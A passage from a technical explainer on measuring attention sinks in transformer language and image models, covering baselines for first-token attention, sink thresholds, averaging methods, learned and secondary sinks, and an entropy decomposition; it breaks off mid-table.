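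Knowing the direction of the length effect can also help when comparing studies. Barbero and colleagues found a share of 65 percent in a model trained and tested without a BOS token, while the small default model of Gu and colleagues had 18 percent. Barbero and colleagues used much longer test inputs, which should have lowered their figure, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps their model's larger size or its longer training, on 30 billion tokens instead of 5 billion.

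Barbero and colleagues also found that models trained on longer contexts develop more sinks, with almost none at a training length of 128 tokens. The first token's share of attention can still fall when a given trained model reads a longer input.

### A sink mass of "eighty times" an even split

In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) define "sink mass" as the average weight on the first token over all heads in the softmax layers and over the queries from position 2 to T. This average excludes the first query, whose contribution is fixed.

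They compare it with 1/T, however. A sink mass of 0.5 at 160 tokens, they write, is roughly eighty times what an even split would give. But their baseline model uses causal softmax attention, so the second query gives the first token 1/2 under an even split, the third gives it 1/3, and so on. The correct baseline for their measure is

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / (T − 1)

At 160 tokens this is 0.029, and 0.5 is about 17 times as much.

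The same correction applies to their measurements. Rizwan and colleagues trained the baseline model on 96-token inputs and then tested it on inputs up to eight times as long:

| Input length | Sink mass | Multiple of 1/T | Even causal attention | Multiple of even causal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.316 | 30 | 0.044 | 7 |
| 192 | 0.239 | 46 | 0.025 | 9 |
| 384 | 0.183 | 70 | 0.014 | 13 |
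| 768 | 0.126 | 97 | 0.008 | 16 |

Because the multiple rises from 30 to 97, Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the sink gets worse with length, even though its share of attention shrinks. With the correct baseline, the multiple roughly doubles instead of tripling. Even this increase doesn't prove that the heads' preference grew, because the hypothetical head with a constant ratio of 55 also rises, from 9 times the even baseline at 64 tokens to 22 times at 1,024.

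The choice of baseline matters most when the sink mass is low. One control model has a sink mass of 0.049 at 96 tokens, which is almost five times 1/T but only slightly above the 0.044 that uniform causal attention would give. So on average the model has hardly any sink.

In a planned test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with a context window of one million tokens, the sink will count as fixed if attention to the first token stays below 0.05 at every length. That limit is about 25 times what the token would receive if attention were spread evenly at 4,000 tokens, and about 3,700 times at one million. The limit is a reasonable cap on the first token's share of attention, but at long lengths a model could meet it while still strongly preferring that token.

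### Comparing scores across lengths

Because of the causal mask, one long run is enough to measure the effect of length. No token can attend to later ones, so the first 64 tokens have the same attention weights in a 1,024-token run as they would in a 64-token run. The score for any shorter length is therefore the average of the attention matrix's first column over that many rows. Publishing these scores as a curve, next to the even-attention baseline, would let readers compare studies that used different lengths.

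Another simple correction is to average over the same query positions in every model. Xiao and colleagues used just one position, plotting only the attention from the 4,096th token to the first. This excludes the first query, which can attend only to itself, and attention spread evenly over all the tokens would give the first one a weight of exactly 1/4,096. They often found weights above one half, which is more than 2,000 times that baseline.

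To compare the strength of the preference at different positions, one can solve the earlier formula for r:

rᵢ = (i − 1) · Aᵢ₁ / (1 − Aᵢ₁)

The ratio r is the first token's weight divided by the average weight of the other tokens the query can attend to. It equals 1 under even attention at any length, and it stays constant if the first token's lead over the others stays constant. In the invented head, "overnight" gives "The" a weight of 0.81, so r is about 13. A weight of one half gives a ratio of 63 at position 64 but 4,095 at position 4,096. Because r grows without limit as the weight approaches 1, averaging its logarithm over queries is safer and keeps a few extreme values from dominating the result.

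## When the sink is not on the first token

All of these corrections for length still apply only to the first column of the attention matrix. A low average in that column can mean that a head has no sink, that the sink is on another token, that several tokens share it, or that the attention goes to a learned parameter that isn't a token.

### Moving the sink during training

Gu and colleagues moved the sink on purpose. They trained small models on text joined together and cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens. In some runs they changed the first few tokens of every chunk, then measured the sink-head share at each position with the usual threshold of 0.3.

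| Change to every training chunk | Share at position 1 | Where the sink appeared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | Position 1 |
| Random token at position 1 | 27.03% | Position 1 |
| Random token at position 2 | 20.99% | Position 1 |
| Random tokens at positions 1 and 2 | 1.98% | Position 2 (14.08%) |
| Same token always at position 1 | 74.11% | Position 1 |
| Same token always at position 2 | 0.00% | Position 2 (69.03%) |
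| Same token always at position 3 | 0.00% | Position 3 (69.64%) |

With two random tokens, between 14.08 and 16.06 percent of the model's heads have a sink on one of the first two tokens, not far below the 18.18 percent of the unchanged model. But the share at position 1 falls by almost nine-tenths, so measuring only the first token would make it look as if the model had nearly lost its sink. For the models in the last two rows, a first-token measurement would find no sink heads, even though more than two-thirds of the heads have a sink.

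The sink also moved when Gu and colleagues let the first five tokens of each input attend to one another and trained the model to predict only the tokens after them. It still formed on a single token, but this could be any of the five. Normally, only the first token is forced to attend entirely to itself. Here it could also attend to the other four, so the result fits the finding by Kiya and colleagues that enforced self-attention helps create sinks.

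### Sinks outside the token sequence

A sink can be something other than a token. In another set of runs, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key that every query could attend to. In the simplest version, the key's value vector was always zero, so attention to the key added nothing to the head's output and only reduced the weight left for the tokens.

| Addition to each head | Share on the addition | Share on the first token | Validation loss |
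|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned token in front of the text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The sink moved to any addition that had a key, but stayed on the first token when the addition had only a value. The models predicted text equally well in every case. The first-token share of 0.00 percent is misleading here, because the share of heads with a sink somewhere is about four times as high as in the unmodified model.

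The extra key keeps the sink only as long as attending to it adds little to the head's output. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving the key fixed value vectors of different lengths. At length 1, 70.03 percent of heads had their sink on the extra key. This fell to 44.43 percent at length 5 and 1.51 percent at length 20, where 25.88 percent of heads had their sink on the first token instead. Attention to a long value vector adds a constant to the head's output that the rest of the model has to cancel. Validation loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72, so models of practically the same quality can have first-token shares of 0 and 26 percent.

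OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models have a simpler version of the extra key, which Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe as a single learned number z per head in the denominator of the softmax:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(z) + exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

The weights on the tokens now sum to less than 1, and the rest goes to the learned sink. In the last row of the invented head for "The river froze overnight", the exponentials added up to 24.8, of which "The" contributed 20.1. A learned sink with z = 3 adds another 20.1 to the denominator, so the weight on "The" falls from 0.81 to 0.45. "The" still receives 81 percent of the attention that goes to tokens. As with Elastic-Softmax, the raw weight can fall while the preference stays the same.

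Fu, Zeng and colleagues write that this design eliminates the first-token sink, and their attention maps of GPT-OSS show none. The company MiniMax got a different result with the design in a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters and 16 layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learned sink took up much of the attention in some heads but little in others, where the first token remained the dominant sink. Perplexity didn't improve consistently either, so MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final model.

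The first token stopped being a sink in the small models with a learned key but not in MiniMax's pilot. This may be because a learned key's score varies by query, as the first token's does, whereas z is the same for every query. The first token may therefore work better than z for a head whose sink must be strong for some queries and absent for others. Neither group tested this, and the models also differ in size and architecture.

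Because of this mixed result, calculations for models with a learned sink need both the weight on the first token and the weight on the learned sink. Fu, Zeng and colleagues use a single "sink weight", which is the weight on the first token in ordinary models and the weight on the learned sink in models like GPT-OSS. In the MiniMax heads where the first token remained dominant, the weight on the learned sink would be low even though those heads have a strong sink.

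### When every token is a sink

Gu and colleagues also ran trained models on unusual inputs, including random tokens and a single token repeated throughout. The table gives the share of heads with a first-token score above 0.3.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
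| Llama 3 8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

Random tokens reduce the share only moderately, so the sink doesn't depend on meaningful text. Repeating one token removes the sink completely in three models. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which adds no position information to the hidden states. All copies of the token therefore start with the same hidden state and have the same value vector in the first layer. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights, so every copy also leaves the layer with the same hidden state. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

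As a result, all the copies develop the massive activations that normally mark the first token. Each copy is as good a sink as the first, so attention spreads roughly evenly over all 64 tokens. Looking for the sink at other positions doesn't help, because no position receives close to 0.3 of the attention.

Every copy has the same value vector as the first token, so the head outputs that vector whether it gives the first token all of its attention or a sixty-fourth. A share of 0.00 percent would therefore affect the rest of the model in the same way as a share of 100 percent.

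GPT2-XL keeps its sink when a token is repeated because it adds a different learned vector at each position, so the copies aren't identical. When Gu and colleagues replaced the vector for position 1 with the one for position 5, the first token's share on repeated tokens fell from 62.28 to 0.20 percent. When they swapped the two vectors, the sink moved to position 5, which had a share of 57.63 percent, while position 1 had 1.44 percent. The sink in this model depends on the position vector, whereas the rotation of the first token's key hardly mattered in the models that Kiya and colleagues tested.

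### Sinks on punctuation and line breaks

In ordinary text, a delimiter often acts as a sink alongside the first token, as the first full stop or line break does in Llama-2-7B. Su and colleagues list delimiters and words with little meaning among the usual sinks of large language models. In BERT, they describe early heads attending to the marker that opens the text, middle heads to the separator, and deep heads to punctuation. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that attention in the open model OLMo-2 often gathers on punctuation.

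When a head splits its sink attention between the first token and a full stop, the position of the full stop can bring the head's first-token score below the threshold. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to sinks. All of that half goes to the first token until the first full stop appears, and afterwards the two tokens share it equally. On 64 tokens without a full stop, the first-token score is 0.51. With a full stop at position 40 it is 0.41, and with one at position 11 it is 0.297, which is below the threshold. The full stop's own score is 0.25, which is also too low. Averaging over many passages reduces this effect, but doesn't remove it if most passages contain an early delimiter.

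### Secondary sinks in the middle layers

The delimiter sinks in Llama-2-7B appear at the same depth as the first token's sink and last as long. In December 2025, Wong, Zhang and colleagues described another kind in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*: tokens that turn into sinks partway through the network. They looked for these tokens by feeding long solutions to mathematics problems into models from 11 families.

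In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one text behave normally up to layer 22. The feed-forward block of that layer then turns their hidden states towards the BOS token's. After that, they have very large hidden states and small keys and values, as the BOS token does. Secondary sinks like these are mostly tokens such as line breaks, spaces and digits. They draw less attention than the BOS token and last between 2 and 22 layers. Many Qwen models and models derived from them have such sinks, but the Llama 3.1, CodeLlama and Mathstral models that Wong and colleagues tested have none.

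In the DeepSeek model, the BOS token's average score falls and then rises again across the layers, and secondary sinks appear around the lowest point. Wong and colleagues suggest that these sinks compensate for the weaker BOS sink. The causal mask limits how much of the dip this can explain. In the text above, no query before position 1,120 can attend to any of the three secondary sinks, so if the BOS score is low for those queries too, their attention must be going to other tokens. One could test the explanation by comparing the dip for queries before and after the first secondary sink, and checking whether the attention the BOS token loses matches what the secondary sinks gain.

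A test on 64-token passages would probably miss these sinks in the DeepSeek model, where Wong and colleagues found only 75 in 30 long solutions. On the same 30 texts, Qwen2-7B had 7 and its mathematical version, Qwen2-Math-7B, had 68,709. Wong and colleagues see this difference as a sign that secondary sinks support reasoning. But the two models also use very different rotation speeds to mark position, so the mathematical training may not be the only cause.

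The count of 68,709 also depends on how Wong and colleagues define a sink. They count a token if the cosine similarity between its hidden state and that of the BOS token exceeds 0.95, meaning the two vectors point in almost the same direction. This takes much less memory than storing every attention matrix for texts of thousands of tokens, but it doesn't measure attention. The count for Qwen2-Math-7B comes to about 2,290 tokens per text. If all of them were sinks in the same layer, a query at the end of the text could give each at most 0.0004 of its attention on average. Attention scores are therefore needed to identify which of the counted tokens are strong sinks.

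### Image generators without a first-token sink

Image-generating diffusion transformers are a harder case because the first position has no special status. They start from random noise and refine the whole image over many steps, with no causal mask, so every query can attend to every key. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3, whose attention covers the image patches and the prompt's words in one sequence.

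For each head and step, they averaged each column of the attention matrix over all queries and took the token with the highest average as the sink. They write that this was the first token, at position zero, in less than 0.1 percent of cases, although their own results by layer give an upper limit of 0.2 percent for two of the three layers. The strongest sinks lay roughly between positions 4,016 and 4,231. A token chosen at random from a sequence of that length would be the first one in about 0.02 percent of cases, so a match rate this low is no evidence of attraction to the first position.

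In layer 12, the strongest sink received 9.5 percent of the attention on average, about 400 times what an even split would give. Most heads would still fail the usual test if it measured attention to this sink instead of the first token, because with an average of 9.5 percent, fewer than a third of heads can exceed the 30 percent threshold.

Wu and Summa found that 47,999 of 48,000 sinks were text tokens. They point out that their measure is biased towards text, because it averages over all queries and most queries are image patches. It could therefore miss sinks that receive attention only from text queries. If 5% of the queries were text tokens and all of them gave one key their full attention, that key would score only 0.05. Averaging separately over image queries and text queries would solve the problem.

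They also blocked attention to the strongest sink of every head in layer 12 on 553 prompts. The similarity score between text and image changed by −0.0005, with a confidence interval that included zero. In a smaller test on 64 prompts, blocking the strongest sink changed the look of the image more than six times as much as blocking a random token. The sink affects how the image looks but, judging by the similarity score, isn't needed to make the image fit the prompt.

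### Measures that work at any position

Blayney and colleagues studied looped models, which run the same layers several times, and needed measures that don't depend on the first token. They used two such measures alongside the sink-head share.

Column-sum concentration starts from the amount of attention that each token receives. The sum of column j divided by T is its share of all attention, ĉⱼ, and for the first token this is the first-token score. The concentration is one minus the entropy of these shares, scaled so that it runs from 0 for equal columns to 1 for a single column that receives everything:

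C = 1 + (1/log T) · Σⱼ ĉⱼ log ĉⱼ

The mixing score is computed from the rows of the attention matrix instead. The entropy of each query's attention weights is divided by log i, the highest value the causal mask allows for the query at position i, and the results are averaged over all queries except the first. The score is 0 if every query attends to a single token and 1 if every query spreads its attention evenly.

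The next table applies both measures to five invented heads on 64 tokens.

| Attention pattern | First-token score | Column-sum concentration | Mixing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All on the fifth token once it appears, before that on the first | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Evenly over the first four tokens | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Every token on itself | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
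| Evenly over all available tokens | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1 |

The first-token score does not detect the sink in the second row or, at a threshold of 0.3, the split sink in the third. The concentration detects both, but it doesn't identify which token is the sink, and it is low for heads that attend sharply to a different token each time, as in the fourth row. The mixing score is low for this sharp head, but also for the two heads with a complete sink in the first two rows, so it doesn't distinguish between them. When the mixing score is low, a high concentration therefore points to a sink, and a low concentration to a head that follows position or content.

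Blayney and colleagues adjusted the mixing score for the causal mask but not the concentration, so evenly spread attention scores 0.10 in the last row instead of 0. The concentration also depends on input length. If n of the T tokens share all the attention equally, it is about 1 − log n / log T, so a four-token sink scores 0.67 on 64 tokens and 0.80 on 1,024. First-token scores tend to fall as the input grows.

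The measures can also differ in stability. In the looped model Huginn-0125, hidden states sometimes keep circling instead of settling as the loop repeats. On the prompt where this was most pronounced, the sink-head share varied from loop to loop while the other two measures stayed broadly the same. The sink-head share may have varied more because it uses a threshold.

Outlier rules identify which tokens are sinks. Su and colleagues describe one that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than τ times the average over all tokens, with τ = 1,000 as an example. In a softmax model, the average total is exactly 1, and no token can receive more than T, the number of tokens in the text. With τ = 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore can't have a sink, even if every query gives the first token all its attention. At 4,096 tokens, the first token needs an average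 weight of about 0.24. The rule gets easier to pass as the text grows, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.3 gets harder. The outlier rule is also harder for late tokens to pass, since a token halfway through the text can receive at most T/2.

Wu and Summa chose the token with the highest average attention. This method needs no threshold, but it always labels some token a sink, even in a head that spreads its attention evenly. Whether the chosen token is really a sink therefore depends on how much attention it receives.

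The position-by-position scores of Gu and colleagues show where a sink is and how strong it is, but they can be misleading at the last few positions, where each score averages over only a few queries, or just one for the last token. In a head where every token attends only to itself, the last token scores 1, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.33, so all three pass the threshold. A search over all positions would count this head as a sink head unless it excluded the end of the text or required a minimum number of queries.

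## Which heads, layers and queries are averaged

On a 64-token input, Llama-2-7B produces 65,536 attention weights on the first token, one for each query in each of its 1,024 heads. The sink ratio averages these weights over queries, layers and heads, so models that behave very differently can have the same ratio, even when the sink is on the first token.

### A head that acts on a few queries

Averaging over queries can hide how a head's attention changes from one query to another. One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) described it as the "apostrophe head", and Barbero and colleagues later examined it again.

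Barbero and colleagues ran the head on "Hello! I've been well. I hope that you're doing well." This text has 18 tokens, including the BOS token, and only "ve" and "re" follow an apostrophe. If the head switched completely between its two modes, its first-token score would be 16/18, or 0.89. On a text without apostrophes, it would be 1. The BOS token has the shortest value vector in the text and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds little to most tokens and a lot to two of them.

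An average score such as 0.89 doesn't show how a head's attention to the first token varies from query to query. Suppose one head gives the first token a weight of 1 on 95 of 100 queries and attends only to other tokens on the remaining five. Another head gives the first token a weight of 0.95 on every query. Both heads score 0.95, and both count as sink heads at any threshold below 0.95.

Training can produce the first pattern from scratch. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a single-head model trained on a task in which one trigger token calls for a special response. Over 1,000 test inputs, the head gave the first token a weight close to 1 at every position except the trigger. In a 64-token input with one trigger, the only query that matters for the task can change the score by less than 0.02, so such a head would score at least 0.98 even if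 it gave the first token no weight at the trigger.

Some researchers count queries instead of averaging over them. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a study of image models, counts a sink only if at least 90 percent of a head's queries give the same key a weight of 0.5 or more. A head that gives the first token all its attention on 80 percent of queries and none on the rest fails this test despite an average score of 0.8. A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.5 on 90 percent of queries and 0 on the rest passes with a score of 0.45. Both of the invented heads above pass, so this rule doesn't distinguish them either. The share of queries with a first-token weight below 0.5 would distinguish them, since it is 5 percent for the first head and zero for the second.

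Researchers usually average over texts as well. Gu and colleagues compared the 17 kinds of text in the Pile, a large training dataset, and found that the kind of text hardly affected the sink-head share. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, compared individual prompts. They selected the passages with the strongest and weakest sinks from 20,000 passages of educational web text, and found clear differences in the middle and last layers of Pythia 410M. The two results are compatible because an average over many passages can stay the same while single passages differ widely.

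### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The kind of average also matters. In *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) measured ten models in two ways. They kept only the attention that later queries give to the first 64 tokens and rescaled each row to sum to 1. For the first measure, they took the arithmetic mean of the first token's weight. For the second, they took the geometric mean of each token's weights over the queries and rescaled these means to sum to 1.

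In Pythia-70M, the first token's share was 0.08 with the arithmetic mean and 0.43 with the geometric mean. In Pythia-160M it went from 0.28 to 0.69, and in Llama-3.2-1B from 0.84 to 0.94. An invented head with two queries and three keys shows how this happens:

| | First token | Token a | Token b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Query 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
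| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Neither query gives the first token more than 0.20, but its share in the last row is 0.53. A geometric mean is low if any of the weights is close to zero. Content tokens often receive a large weight from one query and almost none from the next. The first token's weight is steadier, so rescaling gives it most of what the content tokens lose.

The figure of 0.43 for Pythia-70M is a geometric mean, so it doesn't mean that 43 percent of the model's attention goes to the first token. Papamichalis and Ruane use the geometric mean, which suits their purpose of comparing heads by the ratios between their weights. Comparing Pythia-70M's sink ratio with other published ones requires the arithmetic mean.

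The geometric mean also hides occasional activity more than the arithmetic mean does. Suppose the first invented head above has weights of 0.999 and 0.001 instead of 1 and 0, with all content tokens treated as a single key. The five queries on which the head attends to content lower the arithmetic mean to 0.95, but they lower the rescaled geometric mean only to 0.998.

Even the arithmetic figures cover only attention to the first 64 keys. In GPT-2, the first tokens received between 49 and 61 percent of all attention, depending on whether Papamichalis and Ruane kept 32, 64 or 128 of them. GPT-2's arithmetic mean of 0.68 would correspond to roughly 0.33 to 0.41 of all attention, assuming that the first token's share of the attention to those tokens doesn't depend on how much attention they receive together.

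### How the sink changes with depth

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues calculated the sink-head share for each layer of six models, using 7,500 school mathematics problems and a threshold of 0.3. The share is low at first, then rises steeply when the BOS token develops massive activations, in some models almost to 1. This usually happens within the first six layers. In Pythia 410M it always happens at layer 5, but the strength of the sinks after that depends on the prompt.

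The network can be divided into three phases. Attention is spread widely in roughly the first fifth of the layers, though in some models this phase lasts only one layer. Sinks dominate from there to about 85 percent of the depth. In the last layers, many heads attend to the current token or the one before it instead.

A mean over the whole model doesn't show how attention sinks vary across layers. If a 24-layer model has a sink-head share of 0 in the first five layers, 0.9 in the next 16 and 0.4 in the last three, its overall share is 0.65, the same as that of a model with 0.65 in every layer. In SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the first token's share of attention was between 0.01 and 0.15 in the first twelve layers and between 0.68 and 0.92 in all later ones. The mean over all layers falls between these two ranges, where no individual layer's share lies.

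Rizwan and colleagues report both the mean and the value for the layer with the strongest sink. They cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention on average but 83 percent in one layer. In their own small softmax model, the figures were 32 and 63 percent.

The depth profile also depends on the threshold. Barbero and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.8, write that the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models look much more active than the others, meaning that their sinks are weaker. In the profile above, sinks are strongest in the middle. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 on the related Llama 3 8B and found shares of 0.85 to 1.0, with massive activations in almost every layer. Both descriptions can be correct if many heads in the middle layers score between 0.3 and 0.8.

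In some models, the design determines how the profile varies across layers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models alternate between layers with full attention and layers with a sliding window, and in the 20-billion-parameter version the sink-head share rises and falls from layer to layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that this is because heads in the windowed layers often can't reach the BOS token. They found clear BOS sinks in the middle of the network despite the model's learned sinks, whereas the attention maps published by Fu, Zeng and colleagues showed none. Maps of a few layers could easily miss an alternating pattern. For such models, separate averages for the two types of layer are more informative than one overall figure.

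### Hybrid models with few softmax layers

Hybrid models combine softmax attention with linear layers, which store the earlier text in a fixed-size state. Rizwan and colleagues leave the linear layers out of the sink mass because they don't distribute a fixed amount of attention over the tokens. That leaves 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 and two of the eight layers in the small hybrids they trained.

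Leaving the linear layers out of the average is better than counting them as zeros. If they counted as zeros, Kimi K3's sink mass couldn't exceed 24/93, or 0.26, even if every softmax head gave the first token all its attention. The small hybrid's sink mass at 96 tokens would fall from 0.183 to 0.046 with no change in its attention. Coefficients like those Nguyen and colleagues calculated for Mamba don't belong in the same average either.

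Rizwan and colleagues warn that a hybrid can have a low sink mass simply because the average excludes most of its layers. This happens only if the remaining layers have weaker sinks than the excluded ones would have had with softmax attention, which is possible because sink strength varies with depth. The softmax layers in the small hybrids are the fourth and eighth, so the fairest comparison is with the same two layers of the pure softmax model, not with the mean of all eight.

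Comparing the strongest layers is even less fair. The strongest layer's value was 0.633 in the softmax model and 0.233 in the hybrid, but the first is the highest of eight values and the second the highest of two. If layer values varied randomly in a normal distribution around the same mean, the highest of eight would average 1.4 standard deviations above that mean and the highest of two 0.6. Part of the difference could therefore come from the number of layers alone.

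### Choosing the threshold

Gu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.3 as a compromise between strictness and stability across input lengths. They did not derive it from a principle. The effect of this choice depends on how the heads' scores are distributed.

Ten invented heads have first-token scores of 0.04, 0.09, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.34, 0.47, 0.62, 0.83 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.41. The last column of the table shows the constant ratio r that a head needs to reach each threshold on 64 tokens, where r is the first token's weight divided by the average weight of the other tokens.

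| Threshold ε | Heads above it | Sink-head share | Ratio r needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 9 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 117 |

A paper could use the same ten heads to report either that most heads have a sink or that few do. The thresholds also differ more than they seem to, because raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 doubles the preference a head needs, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 multiplies it by 13.

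In other models, the choice of threshold hardly matters. If five of a model's ten heads scored below 0.1 and the other five above 0.85, the share of heads above the threshold would be 50 percent at all three thresholds. In real models, based on counts by Kiya and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 would add 19 percentage points to the share in Mistral-7B but only 0.3 in Llama-2-7B.

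The best threshold also depends on which models are being compared. In Llama 3 8B, 99 percent of the heads score above 0.3, so a larger model could score almost no higher at that threshold. The threshold of 0.8 that Barbero and colleagues used for the Llama 3.1 family can still separate such models, but it would miss most of the sinks in a model whose heads score around 0.5. Fixing the threshold before looking at the results matters more than its exact value, because otherwise researchers can pick the one that makes a difference look largest.

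### Equal means, different heads

Two models with the same mean can also differ in how much first-token attention varies between their heads. Papamichalis and Ruane measured an arithmetic mean of 0.68 for both GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model. To compare the spread, they divided the standard deviation of the heads' first-token shares by the mean, using the geometric averages.

They also removed the 20 percent of heads whose attention was most similar to another head's, comparing heads once with the first token included and once without it. The table gives the perplexity after each pruning.

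| | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean on the first token | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Spread across heads | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Perplexity before pruning | 43.5 | 14.8 |
| Pruned with the first token included | 74.5 | 111.5 |
| Pruned with the first token left out | 106.3 | 28.1 |
| Pruned at random (two attempts) | 171 and 314 | 30 and 35 |

Including the first token works better for GPT-2 and much worse for Qwen2.5. Papamichalis and Ruane suggest that including it helps to distinguish kinds of heads when heads differ in how much attention they give it, but only adds noise when nearly all heads give it the same amount.

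The results show that the mean can't predict which rule suits a model, but they are weaker evidence for this explanation. The two spreads are close, and because the geometric means differ slightly, the standard deviations are even closer, at about 0.33 and 0.30. Leaving out the first token also gave Qwen2.5 a result only slightly better than removing heads at random.

### Selecting heads by their score

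Many studies select the heads with the highest first-token scores and then report those scores. If both steps use the same texts, the reported scores are too high. Some of the selected heads do have strong sinks, but others were selected because those particular texts happened to raise their scores.

Suppose 1,000 heads all have a long-run score of 0.5, and their scores on single passages vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top 100 heads on one passage would average about 0.68. On a new passage, the same heads would average 0.50, because they scored higher only by chance. Real heads differ in their long-run scores, so the top heads would keep part of their lead on a new passage and lose the rest.

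Averaging over more passages reduces the problem. With 100 independent passages, the standard deviation would fall to 0.01 and the top 100 heads would average about 0.52. But more passages of the same kind of text don't help with heads that behave differently on another kind. Someone who selected heads on formal prose without apostrophes could pick the apostrophe head as a nearly perfect sink, but its score would fall on dialogue full of contractions.

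The remedy is to select the heads on one set of texts and measure their scores on another. The same applies to the layer with the strongest sink, because it is also selected by its score. If the conclusion is meant to hold for several kinds of text, the second set needs to include them.

Papamichalis and Ruane applied this principle to models instead of heads. In all nine of their language models, a spread of 0.36 or less went with one kind of pruning rule and a spread of 0.42 or more with the other. They had chosen these limits after seeing the results for those models. They then fixed the limits and recorded predictions for three new models before pruning them. The prediction was right for DistilGPT2, with a spread of 0.51, and wrong for OPT-125M, with 0.28. SmolLM2-135M fell on the boundary, so the limits gave no prediction for it. Papamichalis and Ruane now present the limits only as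 a description of the original nine models.

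## Separating the sink's share from the rest of the attention

An attention row shows how much of its attention a query gives the sink and how it divides the rest among the content tokens. The sink ratio measures only the first of these, no matter how it is averaged. For example, two heads could both give the first token 0.9 of their attention but give the remaining 0.1 to entirely different tokens.

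In the last row of the invented head for "The river froze overnight", the sink's share, s, is 0.81. The other three weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. This list, π, describes how the query divides its remaining attention. Together, s and π determine the whole row:

p = (s, (1 − s)π)

The numbers in π are the weights the content tokens had after "The" dropped out of the cache. They depend only on those tokens' scores, so the sink can grow or shrink without changing them.

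Anyone who compares heads or summarises their rows has to decide whether to keep the sink or to drop it and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. Papamichalis and Ruane point out that researchers rarely state which they did, and that the choice can reverse their conclusions.

### How a growing sink lowers entropy

Entropy is a common measure of how widely a query spreads its attention:

H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

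It is 0 if one token receives everything and log D if D tokens receive equal weights. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Writing each content weight as (1 − s)πⱼ splits its logarithm into two parts:

H(p) = −s log s − Σ (1 − s)πⱼ · [log(1 − s) + log πⱼ]

Because the πⱼ sum to 1, this simplifies to

H(p) = H_b(s) + (1 − s)H(π)

The first term, H_b(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s), is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else. Its maximum is about 0.69, at s = 0.5. H(π) is the entropy of how attention is divided among the content tokens, and 1 − s is the share of attention those tokens receive.

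In the example, H(π) is 0.98 and H(p) is 0.67. If the score of "The" rises from 3 to 5, its weight grows to 0.97 and H(p) falls to 0.17. H(π) stays at 0.98 because the other tokens' shares of the remaining attention don't change.

With π fixed, entropy rises with s up to s = 1/(1 + exp H(π)) and then falls. This turning point is 0.27 in the example and always lies below one half, so once the sink has half the attention, any further growth lowers the entropy.

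The order of two models can therefore depend on whether the sink is in the calculation. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured the average attention entropy of three Llama models on web text, with and without the first token:

| Model | First token kept | First token dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.40 | 2.42 |
| 3B | 1.21 | 2.54 |
| 8B | 1.21 | 2.61 |

With the first token, the smallest model has the most widely spread attention of the three. Without it, the smallest model has the least.

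The identity is exact for a single row, so averaging over many rows requires computing both terms for each row and then averaging them. Putting the mean sink share into the formula gives a different result, because H_b is nonlinear and because s and H(π) can vary together.

### A comparison that reverses

Comparisons between heads have the same problem. Papamichalis and Ruane illustrate it with three attention rows, p, q and r, which appear here as columns:

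| Attention to | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
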